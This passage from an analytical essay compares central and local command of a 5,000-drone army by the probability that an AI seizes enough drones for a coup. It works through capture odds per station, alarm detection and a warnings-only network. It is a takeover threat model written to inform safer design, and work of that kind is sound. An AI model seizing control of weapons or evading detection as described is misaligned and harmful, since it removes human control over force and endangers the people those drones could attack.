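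Whether central command makes seizure more likely also depends on how many drones the AI needs. Suppose all 5,000 drones are in contact and the AI has a 5 per cent chance of capturing a central headquarters. Under local command, it would have to capture the stations separately. The table shows its chance of capturing enough of them, assuming that each attempt succeeds or fails independently.

| Chance of capturing each station | At least 10 stations (500 drones) | At least 50 stations (2,500 drones) |
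|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8% | Practically zero |
| 10% | 55% | Practically zero |
| 20% | 99.8% | Practically zero |

If the AI needs half the fleet, local command is much safer than a headquarters with a 5 per cent risk of capture, even when the stations are four times easier to capture. If it needs only 500 drones, as Davidson's 10 per cent figure would imply, local command is safer only when each station is nearly as well protected as headquarters. An army that divides command but protects the stations poorly could therefore make a seizure large enough for a coup more likely.

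Breaking into many stations gives defenders more chances to notice. If each of 100 attempts independently has a 5 per cent chance of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent. The alarm helps only if the crew that notices can warn the others. The army could give its stations a shared network that carries warnings but no orders or software. This would keep some benefits of central command without letting an intruder retask the drones through the network.

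The speed of detection could also change the ranking. If most failures are accidents or outside attacks, and a trustworthy headquarters can spot them within minutes, central command may be the best design because it can recall every drone still in contact. If detection takes hours and an attack takes 15 minutes, being able to recall drones helps little.

Local command could also lose its safety advantage if an army short of people let software approve the launches at each station. That advantage came from the crews' separate judgements, which would be gone if all 100 stations ran the same AI.
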